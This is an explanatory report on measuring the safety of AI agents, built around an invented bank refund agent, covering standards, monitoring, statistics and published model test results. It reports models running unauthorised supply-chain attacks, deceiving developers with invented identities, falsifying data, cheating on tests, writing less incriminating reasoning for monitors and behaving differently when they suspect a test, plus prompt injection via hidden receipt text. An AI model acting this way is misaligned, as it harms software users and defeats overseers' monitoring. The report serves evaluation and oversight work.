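### NIST's standards for agents are unfinished

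American organisations often look to NIST for security standards, but it has not yet finished one for agents. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February and aims to produce voluntary guidelines and support industry-led standards. NIST now writes "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a September 2026 executive order requires it, so recent titles can sound more dramatic than their contents.

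The most detailed document so far is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and CISA. Its ten voluntary practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, but may also apply to those that deploy them. They include scoring the severity of both incidents and near misses, running drills, and giving outsiders a way to report problems. Organisations are also advised to verify and strengthen containment before restarting an agent, because a repair can be incomplete, as OpenAI's was in July.

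The document defines an incident differently from the bank. Its definition covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take, and an attacker's hidden instruction counts as an instruction. If the refund agent pays a thief because of hidden text in a forged receipt, the bank counts an incident, but the agencies would not count a "control incident". A bank would need to account for this difference when comparing its numbers with a developer's.

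Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) sets out NIST's ten principles for agents' identities. They would give each agent its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and temporary access and a record that the agent cannot alter. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, NIST admits that current technology doesn't fully meet all ten.

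Other work is further off. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* is a project to adapt its main catalogue of security controls to AI, with versions planned for single agents and for groups of agents. In an outline published in January, NIST (2026) puts the volume on agents last in the release order and expects to finish the series in 2027. NIST also plans to update its guidance on incident response and on keeping logs, but has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

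In the meantime, security teams can use the "Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026" from OWASP, a non-profit known for its rankings of common software weaknesses. The Five Eyes agencies recommend OWASP's work for thinking through possible attacks and include the list in their further reading. The listed risks include hijacking an agent's goals, misusing its tools and poisoning its memory. The list helps teams find gaps in a test plan. For instance, the bank may have tested for hidden instructions in receipts but never considered that a fraudster could plant a false note in the agent's memory. The list also gives teams common names for causes, which makes repeat findings easier to count, but it doesn't measure how often the bank's own agent fails.

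### Is monitoring on this scale feasible?

The Five Eyes agencies advise operators to monitor all of an agent's operations, including its internal processes. Srikumar and Nguyen object that no mature infrastructure yet exists to do this at scale.

Cost is part of the problem. They argue, for example, that a bank whose agents take on new customers would find it impractically expensive to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool call. Using AI to check activity as it happens costs even more. One set of Anthropic's classifiers raised the cost of running a model by over 20%.

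The evidence is also spread across several organizations. For the refund agent, the provider may hold the model's detailed records, the bank holds the payment records, and the shop knows whether it has already refunded the customer. Srikumar and Nguyen want a shared format showing which model ran, which tools it used and what data it accessed, with privacy protections built in from the start. Those protections matter because a complete log of refund claims would include many customers' complaints and card transactions.

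Somebody also has to read the alerts. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of the 60 wrong payments in June and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,940 claims. It produces 48 correct alerts and about 199 false ones, so about four out of five are false. At ten minutes each, the 247 alerts take about 41 hours a month, which one person could handle alongside other work. A bank with 50 such agents would need about 13 full-time reviewers. The reviewers would also need to understand refunds because, as Srikumar and Nguyen point out, they have to judge whether the agent's decision was defensible.

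The Five Eyes agencies concede much of this, saying that logs can be huge, repetitive and loosely structured, and that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. The objection is convincing for a large company with agents throughout its business, but much less so for a single refund agent. Storing one record for each of 10,000 payments a month is cheap, and most of the cost comes from examining the records.

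### What sampling and risk tiers give up

Srikumar and Nguyen propose monitoring dangerous work closely and recording less about the rest. They point out that network security teams faced the same problem and began to log perhaps one packet of data in every thousand. Anthropic reduced the extra computation its classifiers needed from 23% to about 1% by running a simple check on everything and a more intensive one only on what looked risky.

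Sampling works well for estimating how often common failures happen, but badly for finding rare ones. If the bank examines each claim with probability *f*, and *k* wrong payments go out, the chance that it sees none of them is

(1 − *f*)^*k*

If the bank had sampled 10% of claims, it would almost certainly have seen some of June's 60 wrong payments, probably about six. In January, when there were only 8, it would have had a 43% chance of seeing none. If it had sampled one claim in a thousand, it would have had a 94% chance of seeing none even in June.

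Sampling can also hide patterns across claims. If a fraudster splits a false €900 claim into five claims of €180, a reviewer who reads a 10% sample of claims has only about an 8% chance of seeing two or more of the five. If the bank instead sampled 10% of customers and read all their claims, it would have a 10% chance of seeing all five. Even then, customers and shops outside the sample would have to notice the mistakes themselves.

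Risk tiers have a different weakness. Someone assigns them in advance, so they can go out of date. The refund agent might have been in a low tier in January, when it only paid small sums, and stayed there in May when the bank let it change card details. A quick first check also limits what the more thorough one can find, because nobody looks closely at a claim that the first check wrongly passes.

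For the refund agent, a reasonable compromise would be to record every payment, confirm every change to a card, and read a random 10% of customers' claims, whatever their tier. The bank should keep that percentage the same each quarter. If the bank read only 5%, it would find about half as many wrong payments even if the agent had not changed.

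## Measuring whether an agent has become safer

To show that an agent has become safer, an organisation must compare the agent's record in two periods and rule out other reasons for the difference, such as luck, easier work or a change in which events staff count. Little research helps with this. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) sorted 262 papers on validating agents by their main concern, and found 105 on how agents behave but only 14 on whether the evidence stays valid over time.

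The example below uses new invented figures for a larger bank that runs the same kind of refund agent. The agent's incident rate falls by two-thirds in nine months. Much of that fall disappears once the bank adjusts for the claims being easier, and chance could explain the rest.

### Deciding what counts as an incident

The bank needs a definition that two staff members would apply the same way. As before, it can count every refund that broke a rule and went through, then grade each one by facts that staff can look up. An incident might be minor if the bank recovered the money within a month, serious if the money went to a stranger's card, and critical if a single cause affected more than 100 customers.

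"Could have caused harm" is too vague without such facts. The OECD's database of AI incidents also includes hazards, and its *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) covers the launch of a model that could do serious harm, although nobody had reported any. That standard is useful for a public database, but it would make the refund agent a hazard every day simply because it can move money.

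Severity matters because a total count of failures can hide a rise in one kind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released in September, grades misbehaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking or turning off a monitoring system. Level 4 covers actions that form part of a broader harmful plan. When OpenAI tested Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same tasks, Astra received fewer flags but more for searching for passwords and access keys.

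OpenAI had also increased the number of categories it tracks from 6 to 11, but it graded both models under the new system, so the change doesn't distort the comparison. If the bank broadens its definition in July, it likewise has to regrade January's incidents.

### Choosing the denominator

The agent handles 40,000 claims in one quarter and 60,000 in the next, so the bank has to compare incident rates instead of counts. Incidents per claim is a better measure than incidents per action because customers decide how many claims there are. If a new model takes ten actions to settle a claim instead of five, its rate of incidents per action halves even though it makes as many wrong payments per claim as before.

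Counting failures per run rather than per step also makes the same failures look more alarming. In one exercise, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, put seven models through a total of 122 runs, each with many steps. A single forbidden action would mean a failure in 0.8% of runs but in a far smaller share of steps.

For attacks, the bank should allow for repeated attempts, because a fraudster can keep uploading new receipts. OpenAI reports that Gray Swan, a company that tests how well AI systems resist manipulation, estimated an 8.5% chance that at least one of 15 attempts to mislead Astra with hidden instructions would succeed. If the attempts were independent, each would have about a 0.6% chance of success, but the 8.5% figure is more relevant to the bank.

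### Fixing the comparison in advance

Before quarter 2 begins, the bank should write down which period is the baseline, what it will count, how it will calculate uncertainty and what result it would accept as an improvement. Otherwise it can pick the most flattering comparison afterwards. If it tracks ten unrelated measures and nothing has changed, each measure has a 2.5% chance of appearing to improve under the usual 95% intervals, so there is about a 22% chance that at least one will.

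An unusually bad quarter makes a misleading baseline. If the agent averages 18 incidents a quarter, chance alone will produce 24 or more in about one quarter out of ten. Managers are most likely to act after a quarter like that, and the next one will probably be better whether or not their fix worked, an effect called regression to the mean. A baseline that covers several quarters reduces this problem. It also helps account for seasonal changes, because January, when customers file claims about Christmas presents, is best compared with the previous January.

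The bank also has to decide when to end a test. If staff stop as soon as the result looks good, they will overstate the improvement. AISI has published a tool called optstop that keeps an evaluation running until the estimate is precise or stable enough.

Finally, the bank should record every quarter how many claims came in, how large they were, what kinds of shop they concerned, which model handled them and how many of them staff reviewed. Much of this is hard to reconstruct a year later.

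### Three quarters of refund claims

The invented results are as follows.

| Quarter | Claims | Incidents | Incidents per 1,000 claims | Ratio to quarter 1 | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40,000 | 24 | 0.60 | | |
| 2 | 60,000 | 21 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.32 to 1.05 |
| 3 | 60,000 | 12 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.17 to 0.67 |

A ratio of 0.58 means that the rate in quarter 2 was 58% of the rate in quarter 1. The interval shows which true ratios are reasonably compatible with the counts. If *a* and *b* are the numbers of incidents in the two quarters, a standard approximation is

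ratio × e^(±1.96 × √(1/*a* + 1/*b*))

For quarter 2, √(1/24 + 1/21) is about 0.30. Multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.59, and e^0.59 is about 1.80. The bank divides 0.58 by 1.80 to get the lower end of the interval and multiplies it by 1.80 to get the upper end.

The number of claims affects the ratio, but the width of the interval depends only on the number of incidents. A bank with millions of claims and a dozen incidents still has a very uncertain estimate of its trend.

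The rate in quarter 2 was 42% lower than in quarter 1, but the interval for the ratio includes 1, so the agent may not have changed. Quarter 3 looks much better, since even the upper end of its interval, 0.67, would mean that the rate had fallen by a third from quarter 1. Comparing quarter 3 with quarter 2 alone would be inconclusive, with a ratio of 0.57 and an interval of 0.28 to 1.16. A board that sees only the change since last quarter could therefore miss a slow but real improvement or decline.

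The formula assumes that incidents are independent, but often they aren't. One forged receipt may fool the agent fifteen times. If the incidents in this example came in pairs with a shared cause, the bank would have half as many independent events, and the interval for quarter 3 would widen to about 0.13 to 0.89.

### Correcting for easier claims

Suppose that in April the bank gave airline claims, which are often large, to a specialist team and gave the agent food-delivery claims instead. High-value claims (those over €100) then fell from 25% of the agent's work to 10%. These claims are harder, and in quarter 1 the agent made 1.8 wrong payments per 1,000 of them, compared with 0.2 per 1,000 other claims.

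The bank can estimate how many incidents an unchanged agent would have had by applying the incident rates from quarter 1 to the claims the agent handled later.

| Claims (invented figures) | Number in quarter 1 | Incidents in quarter 1 | Rate per 1,000 | Number in each later quarter | Incidents expected if nothing changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over €100 | 10,000 | 18 | 1.8 | 6,000 | 10.8 |
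| €100 or less | 30,000 | 6 | 0.2 | 54,000 | 10.8 |
| Total | 40,000 | 24 | 0.60 | 60,000 | 21.6 |

The agent had 21 incidents in quarter 2, almost exactly the 21.6 expected if its behaviour had not changed, so nearly all of the apparent 42% improvement came from easier claims. In quarter 3 it had 12 incidents, 44% fewer than expected, which may be a real improvement.

How sure can the bank be about quarter 3? If 21.6 were known exactly, chance would produce 12 or fewer incidents only about 2% of the time. But 21.6 is an estimate from a single quarter, and half of it comes from just six incidents among the smaller claims. Each of those six adds 1.8 to the expected total, because the agent now handles 1.8 times as many small claims. Each of the 18 high-value incidents adds 0.6. The standard error of the expected total is therefore

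√(0.6² × 18 + 1.8² × 6) ≈ 5.1

When the bank includes both this uncertainty and the chance variation in the later counts, the ratio of actual to expected incidents is 0.97 for quarter 2 (95% interval about 0.52 to 1.82) and 0.56 for quarter 3 (about 0.27 to 1.15). The bank can say that quarter 2 shows no sign of improvement, although it can't rule one out, and that quarter 3 is encouraging but inconclusive. A longer baseline would help more than a more elaborate calculation.

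A change in the mix of claims can even hide a decline in safety. Suppose quarter 2 had 23 incidents, 12 among the high-value claims and 11 among the rest. The agent's incident rates would be 2.0 per 1,000 high-value claims and 0.204 per 1,000 other claims, both slightly worse than in quarter 1, but its overall rate would still have fallen by more than a third.

The correction only covers differences that the bank recorded. If customers also began to attach clearer receipts in April, the claims became easier in a way that this table doesn't show. The correction is also limited to whether the agent improved, while some people also care whether customers are safer. Moving airline claims to specialists may have been an excellent decision, since customers are safer if the specialists make fewer mistakes. The bank can take credit for that, but it can't present it as evidence that the agent improved.

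### Testing on fresh claims

Results from live use reflect changes in the agent's work as well as changes in the agent. A test can separate the two by giving the old and new versions the same claims, with the payment system disconnected.

OpenAI did something similar with 54,218 tasks that its staff had earlier given to coding agents. It kept each conversation up to the last step, had Sol and Astra each produce a new final step, and used another model to imitate the responses of the software tools. Both models faced the same tasks, so a change in the mix of tasks could not explain the difference between them. The imitation wasn't perfect. When OpenAI asked a model to tell Astra's replayed attempts from the originals, the model mistook the replay for the original 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

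The bank should test the agent on claims that neither the bank nor the provider has used to adjust it. Rerunning last quarter's failures shows whether the fixes for them still hold, but the agent could pass all of them and be no better at anything else. The bank should also run each claim several times, because the agent may handle the same claim differently each time. Mirto and colleagues describe this problem for agents generally.

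The agent makes too few errors on ordinary claims for a test of practical size to measure improvement. At the quarter 3 rate, the bank would expect 0.4 wrong payments in 2,000 typical claims. It therefore needs a set of difficult claims, perhaps 1,000 based on recent disputes. If the old version gets 80 wrong and the new one gets 50 wrong, that is strong evidence of improvement on difficult claims, but it doesn't show how often the agent will fail in normal use.

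The bank should also look at which claims changed. Perhaps both versions got the same 20 claims wrong, so the new version corrected 60 failures and introduced 30. Chance would rarely produce a split as uneven as 60 to 30, so the new version is probably better overall. But the 30 new failures may include something serious, such as obeying instructions in a receipt, which the net figure would not show.

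### When incidents are rare

Suppose the bank has never had a critical incident. This is good news, but weaker evidence than it seems. The calculation for Uchibeke's contest applies here too, and it has a convenient short form. After *n* independent claims without an incident, the highest rate per claim that is still compatible with the record at the 95% level is

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the bank's agent handles 60,000 claims in a quarter without a critical incident, its true rate could still be one in 20,000. At that rate, the agent would average three critical incidents a quarter but still have about a 5% chance of having none in a given quarter.

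To be confident that the rate is below one in 100,000, the bank would need 300,000 clean claims, which would take five quarters at this volume. If the provider replaces the model every quarter, the bank can't reach that number unless it can justify treating earlier models' records as evidence about the current one.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock (2016) for the research organisation RAND on how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. In 2013, there were 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars had a death rate no higher than this, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

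Proving an improvement takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if driverless cars caused 20% fewer deaths than human drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it. That would take the same hundred cars around 500 years. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Even these figures are optimistic, because Kalra and Paddock treated the human death rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994.

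Refunds are much more frequent than fatal crashes, so the bank can detect a change in safety more easily, but small improvements are still hard to demonstrate. At a starting rate of 0.60 incidents per 1,000 claims, the bank would need about 82,000 claims in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a halving. For the same chance of detecting a 20% reduction, it would need about 590,000 claims in each period, which would take nearly ten quarters at the later volume.

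One solution is to count something more common. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, an email to a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He pointed out that seat belts and air bags will still stop many crashes from being fatal in driverless cars. On his reading of the RAND graph, a hundred driverless cars each driving 10,000 miles without a crash would be enough to show that they crash no more often than human drivers.

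The bank could similarly count all wrong payments, or all attempted violations, instead of waiting for critical incidents. This works as long as common and severe failures rise and fall together. Seat belts make that fairly plausible for cars, and the €200 limit makes it similarly plausible for refunds. But a new model could make fewer small errors and still be easier to hijack, so the bank should also test separately for the failures it fears most.

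### A lower rate can still mean more harm

In quarter 3 the agent made 0.20 wrong payments per 1,000 claims. If the bank extended the agent to all its customers and it handled 600,000 claims in a quarter at the same error rate, it would make 120 wrong payments. That is five times as many as in quarter 1, although the rate is two-thirds lower. The bank could truthfully report that the agent had become safer while its mistakes affected far more people.

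An acceptable error rate arguably matters more than improvement. Suppose the staff who used to settle the same claims made 0.5 wrong payments per 1,000 (also invented). An agent that stays at 0.20 is still better than the staff it replaced. Improvement also becomes harder to prove as an agent gets safer. To have a good chance of detecting another halving from 0.20, the bank would need about 245,000 claims in each period, so a rule that required proof of improvement would be hardest for the safest agents to meet.

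Showing that an agent meets a set level of safety can be easier than showing that it has become safer. Kalra and Paddock mention that if society accepted driverless cars that were at most slightly worse than human drivers, and the cars were in fact better, testing whether they met that standard might take fewer miles. The bank could similarly accept an agent whose error rate was at most slightly higher than that of its staff.

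A bank can choose a level that its agent already meets, so it has reason to track the trend as well. It can use the level to decide whether the agent may keep running, and the trend to decide whether something needs investigating.

A manager whose bonus depends on an agent becoming safer has a reason to start from a poor baseline. Using the approval test results as the baseline makes this harder, because the manager needed good results to get the agent approved.

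Under-reporting is even easier. A team can grade a serious incident as minor, record it as a near miss, or investigate fewer complaints, and an incident that nobody recorded looks the same in the data as one that never happened. Honest reporting can also make an agent look worse than it is. Kalra and Paddock give a rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles for human drivers but note that the true rate may be about 382. A driverless car that logged every bump could therefore seem twice as dangerous as a human driver when it was equally safe. Similarly, a bank that compares an agent's complete logs with its staff's incomplete ones will overestimate the agent's risk relative to its staff's.

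### What published figures show

AI developers and government testers publish figures for successive models, but these have most of the problems described above. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* describes a 2025 report by AISI. The time AISI's testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, but they still found a way past the safeguards of every system they tested.

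The most detailed recent comparison is between Sol and Astra. OpenAI's report is mostly favourable to the newer model. A test by AISI, described in Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), had the opposite result. It measured how often a model completed a supply-chain attack, which involves planting harmful code in software that other people use.

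| What the test measured | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions misled the model within 15 attempts | 27.0% | 8.5% | OpenAI |
| Flags at severity 3 or above on the same 54,218 tasks | 73 | 34 | OpenAI |
| Unauthorised transactions, with the default instructions on when to ask the user | 7.4% | 4.3% | OpenAI |
| Attacked a planted target outside the assigned task | 55.4% | 0% | OpenAI |
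| Completed a supply-chain attack outside the assigned task | 6.3% | 29.2% | Help Net Security |

The fall from 73 flags to 34 is unlikely to be due to chance. The ratio is 0.47, with a 95% interval of about 0.31 to 0.70 if the counts are independent. But a monitor detected misbehaviour partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. If the monitor caught only half as large a share of Astra's misbehaviour as of Sol's, the two models would have misbehaved almost equally often. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since OpenAI believes that a monitor could detect many highly destructive actions without reading any reasoning. Still, some of the fall in flags may be due to weaker detection.

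The figures for unauthorised transactions are the most relevant to a bank. The tests gave the models ambiguous instructions in realistic office software. Without the default instructions on when to ask the user, the rate of unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% for Sol to 6.8% for Astra, a reduction of 82%. With the default instructions, which users normally have, the rate fell by only 42%, because the instructions had already prevented most of Sol's failures. A provider that quoted only the 82% reduction would exaggerate how much safer its customers had become.

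Here too, the size of the improvement depends on the baseline. Without the default instructions, GPT-5.6 Terra, from the same family as Sol, made unauthorised transactions in 24.6% of tests. Astra is much better than Sol or Terra, but the improvement looks smaller when measured from Terra.

Some tests favour a newer model because of how they were built. OpenAI built one set of jailbreak prompts to defeat its earlier models, and acknowledges that those models' poor scores on it are unsurprising. A different model would probably do better on such a set even if it were no safer overall, just as a new refund agent would probably handle correctly some of the cases the old one got wrong. To guard against this, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in training. It also built some tests only after it had finished training Astra. In one, the agent meets a barrier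 such as an "access denied" message. Sol looked for a way round it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. This is better evidence that the improvement extends to unfamiliar situations.

Other tests become saturated, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the tests can't show further progress. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes common robustness tests as already saturated, and the company has retired two of its older prompt injection tests for this reason. OpenAI also warns that scores from different system cards are generally not comparable, because it changes its policies, data and grading methods, so a reader can't build a reliable trend by copying one number from each card.

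A longer series from AISI, which counts how often models broke the rules in its cybersecurity tests, shows no steady improvement. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 (67 of 475 runs), 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With samples of that size, each rate has a margin of error of about three percentage points, so the three models may well have cheated equally often. AISI reviews transcripts by hand to catch cheating in its published capability tests, but it says only that no cheating went undetected to the best of its knowledge.

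### A newer model that did worse

AISI's supply-chain test, published in September 2026, is the clearest case of a newer model behaving less safely. AISI simulated a hard cybersecurity exercise in which the internet seemed to be available by accident. It switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, so the test measured how the models behave without the protection customers have. Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none. Help Net Security reports that Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews.

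Astra also frequently asked for approval before attacking, which the older models never did. It received an automatic reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes took that as consent. A bank could therefore see both more requests for approval and more violations from a new agent.

The result depends heavily on the instructions. In earlier AISI tests included in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they more clearly ruled it out. Help Net Security doesn't explain why the later figure is so much higher than 12%, or give the number of runs. The percentages are consistent with, for example, 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol in 48 runs each. If the samples were that small, Astra's true rate could be anywhere from about 18% to 43%, and GPT-5.5's could be as high as about 6% despite no recorded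 attacks.

Completing an attack takes skill as well as willingness. Astra is much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so part of the difference may be that older models tried and failed. A successful attack harms the software's users either way, but the distinction between skill and willingness matters to anyone trying to work out whether training has made the model more inclined to break rules.

In OpenAI's test, Sol attacked the planted target many times and Astra never did, but in AISI's test Astra made more supply-chain attacks than Sol. Both results may be correct, because the tests gave the agents different opportunities to attack. "Astra is safer than Sol" is therefore too broad a claim. A bank that hears a similar claim from its provider should ask which tasks and safeguards it covers and what the agent was compared with.

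Gray Swan has since launched a public tracker that runs the same tests on models from many companies. Its first results include how often hidden instructions misled each model within 15 attacks. The rate was 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for an open model from Nvidia, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. These results compare models at one date, so they can help the bank choose a model, but they will show a trend only if Gray Swan keeps the tests comparable as it adds new models.

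### Agents that recognise tests

Test results predict real behaviour only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use. Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they suspect they are being tested. In OpenAI's replay of past tasks, Astra did so in 9.6% of cases and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original work. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found that it voiced this suspicion in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting, and in 50.6% at Astra's highest setting.

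A fall in misbehaviour during tests is weaker evidence of improved safety if newer models recognise more of the tests. Suppose two models misbehave in 10% of the situations they take to be real, and never when they recognise a test. The older model recognises 3% of tests, so it misbehaves in 9.7% of all tests. The newer one recognises half, so it misbehaves in 5%. The published rate would nearly halve even though customers would see no difference.

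In Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of a simulated research task, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo thinks that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests are weak evidence about the model either way, because Astra so often suspected a test and Apollo had only three days. It is therefore hard to tell whether Astra is safer, even though a gap this large would normally be overwhelming evidence of improvement. In another version of the task, Astra falsified nothing in 20,000 runs. The 3/*n* rule would limit the true rate to 0.015%, but only for situations that the model treats in the same way as that test.

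OpenAI tried to remove the problem by excluding every replayed task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer flags at severity 3. This is somewhat reassuring, but the exclusion only covers suspicions that the models wrote down. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and can do more without written reasoning, so it may recognise a test without mentioning it.

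Recognizing a test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. If Astra attacked the software in AISI's test because it correctly concluded that nothing was real, the 29.2% would overstate the danger outside the test. Help Net Security reports that AISI considers this the main limitation of its results. But models can also mistake real systems for simulated ones. OpenAI reports in its system card that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models stated that parts of their surroundings were simulated and then took forbidden actions in real systems.

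The refund agent could recognise a bank's tests too. Invented claims often have unusually tidy names, round amounts and accounts with no history. The bank can make test claims harder to spot by copying the details of real ones, with personal data changed, and mixing them into ordinary work. It can also check whether the agent makes as many mistakes on test claims as on similar real ones that staff have reviewed carefully. If the agent does much better on the tests, the bank should give them little weight and rely on the slower evidence from live claims.

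## Correcting failures and approving changes

Measuring an agent makes it safer only if somebody acts on the results. But each change also makes earlier evidence about the agent less relevant. An organisation therefore needs ways to correct failures and to decide how much testing each change requires.

This example again uses the larger bank, whose refund agent handles 20,000 claims a month. All the bank's figures are invented. Between July and September, the agent attempted 240 violations, or 4 per 1,000 claims. The pre-action check missed 12 of them, or 0.20 per 1,000 claims.

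### One failure, from discovery to cause

On 6 October a clerk noticed that four of the quarter's 12 wrong payments were the same mistake. In each case, both the shop and the bank had refunded the customer. Staff had corrected the payments one at a time, over ten weeks, without seeing the pattern.

All four customers had attached an email from the shop, so that afternoon the bank put a hold on every claim with such an email, about 600 a month. The agent still assesses these claims, but a member of staff has to release the payment. This delays refunds to honest customers, but it lets the bank keep recording what the agent would have done, which it couldn't do if it switched the agent off.

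Staff then replayed the four claims with the payment system disconnected, changing one thing at a time. The agent proposed a payment in 70 of 80 runs (20 per claim) with the email attached, and in 12 without it. The previous model, which the provider still offers, proposed a payment in 15 runs with the email attached. Each shop had written something like "we have issued your refund, please allow five days", and the newer model apparently took this as proof that the bank owed the customer money. Because the runs covered only four claims, the bank still knew little about how the agent reads other emails.

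This explained why the agent proposed duplicate refunds, but not why some of them got past the check. The bank's rules forbid refunding a purchase that the shop has already refunded, and the check had blocked 56 of the 60 duplicates the agent proposed that quarter. The other four got through because the shop's refund hadn't yet reached the bank's records. The failure had two causes, and removing either would have reduced the number of wrong payments.

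### Choosing a fix

| Fix | What the bank would do | What it improves | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New rule | Delay the refund for five days if a shop's email is attached, then check again | The check | As many attempts, fewer escapes; honest customers wait |
| Narrower permissions | Let staff decide every claim with a shop's email | The surroundings | The agent has fewer chances to fail; staff have more work |
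| Better tool | Show the agent and the check any refunds still on their way | The surroundings | Fewer attempts and escapes, as long as the new data is reliable |
| Changed prompt | Instruct the agent that a shop's refund notice is a reason not to pay | The agent | Fewer attempts; the agent may refuse people whose refund never came |
| Retraining | Ask the provider to train the model on similar claims | The agent | Fewer attempts, perhaps on other claims too; slow, and other behaviour may change |
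| Different model | Return to the old model or change provider | The agent | Hard to predict; most of the bank's evidence no longer applies |

The five-day delay would be the quickest fix and might prevent nearly all the duplicate payments, but it would not support a claim that the agent itself had become safer. Chandrasekhar, Gesser and colleagues, lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, add the stronger measures of suspending or retiring an agent that exceeds its authority.

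The bank has little control over retraining, though a deployer can usually control at least some of an agent's prompts, memory and tools. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that propose their own changes, warns that changes to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) may also require extra controls, for example on where the training data came from.

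The bank chose the prompt and the tool, and tested them on 200 old claims that included emails from shops. In 100 of these the shop had already paid, and in the other 100 the customer was owed money. The unchanged agent wrongly paid 38 of the first group and wrongly refused 2 of the second. The new prompt alone cut wrong payments to 11 but raised wrong refusals to 14, which the bank would have missed if it had counted only wrong payments. With both the prompt and the tool, the agent made 4 wrong payments and 3 wrong refusals.

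*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) describes three conditions that a lasting change should meet before it affects later work. Someone should check that the evidence for it extends beyond the case that prompted it, someone with the authority should approve it, and someone should decide which users or systems will receive it. The 200 claims meet the first condition much better than the original four would have.

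### Keeping the failure from coming back

The bank turned half of the 200 claims into a regression test and kept the rest away from anyone who edits the prompt. It reruns the test after every change, even those unrelated to shops' emails. *Generative AI on Wall Street* (2025) similarly recommends that firms retest known problems whenever they propose a material change to an agent.

The test needs to judge the agent's decisions rather than its wording, which varies from run to run. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which covers industrial plants, recommends replaying recorded faults after each update and accepting the update only if a separate validator approves the resulting actions. It also warns that an update is more likely to break the format of the output than the reasoning behind it. At the bank, if the agent began writing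 "140 euros" where the check expects a number, the check could block all its refunds even though its judgement had not worsened. This kind of fault is easy to detect automatically.

### Releasing the new version to a quarter of the claims

The new version first ran beside the old one for a week but couldn't make payments. In November the bank gave it 5,000 of the month's 20,000 claims and lifted the hold on shops' emails for that version only. The bank assigned customers to the two versions at random so that the new one didn't get easier claims, and sent all of each customer's claims to the same version.

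At the old rates, 5,000 claims should produce 20 attempted violations and one escaped violation. If violations occur independently, a count with an average of *m* equals *k* with probability

e^(−*m*) × *m*^*k* / *k*!

The bank can use this to choose an alarm level that chance alone would reach only about 2% of the time, then work out how often the alarm would detect a doubling.

| In 5,000 claims | Expected at the old rate | Expected if the rate doubles | Alarm level | Chance of noticing a doubling |
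|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempted violations | 20 | 40 | 30 or more | 96% |
| Escaped violations | 1 | 2 | 4 or more | 14% |

A month is therefore long enough to detect a doubling in the violations the agent attempts, but far too short to detect a doubling in those that get through. Even if the escape rate had doubled, there would be a 14% chance of seeing no escapes that month. The new version would have to handle 100,000 claims, which would take 20 months, for the expected number of escapes at the old rate to reach 20.

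The log of the pre-action check is the best early evidence because it records about 19 of every 20 attempts. It also lets the bank compare the new version with the old one in the same month, which removes seasonal differences. Because the log only contains violations that the check recognises, the bank also had staff read 500 randomly chosen decisions by the new version in full. They could easily miss a problem that affects one claim in 1,000, but they would probably see one that affects one in 100.

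If the fix had done nothing, the bank would have expected five attempted duplicates in November. It saw none, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The bank moved all claims to the new version in December and waited for another full quarter. At the old rates, the 60,000 claims from January to March would have included about 60 attempted duplicates, of which four would have got through. There were nine attempts and none got through, even though customers return many Christmas presents in January. The drop to nine attempts is very strong evidence that the fix worked. The absence of wrong payments is weaker evidence, since chance alone would produce it about 2% of the time.

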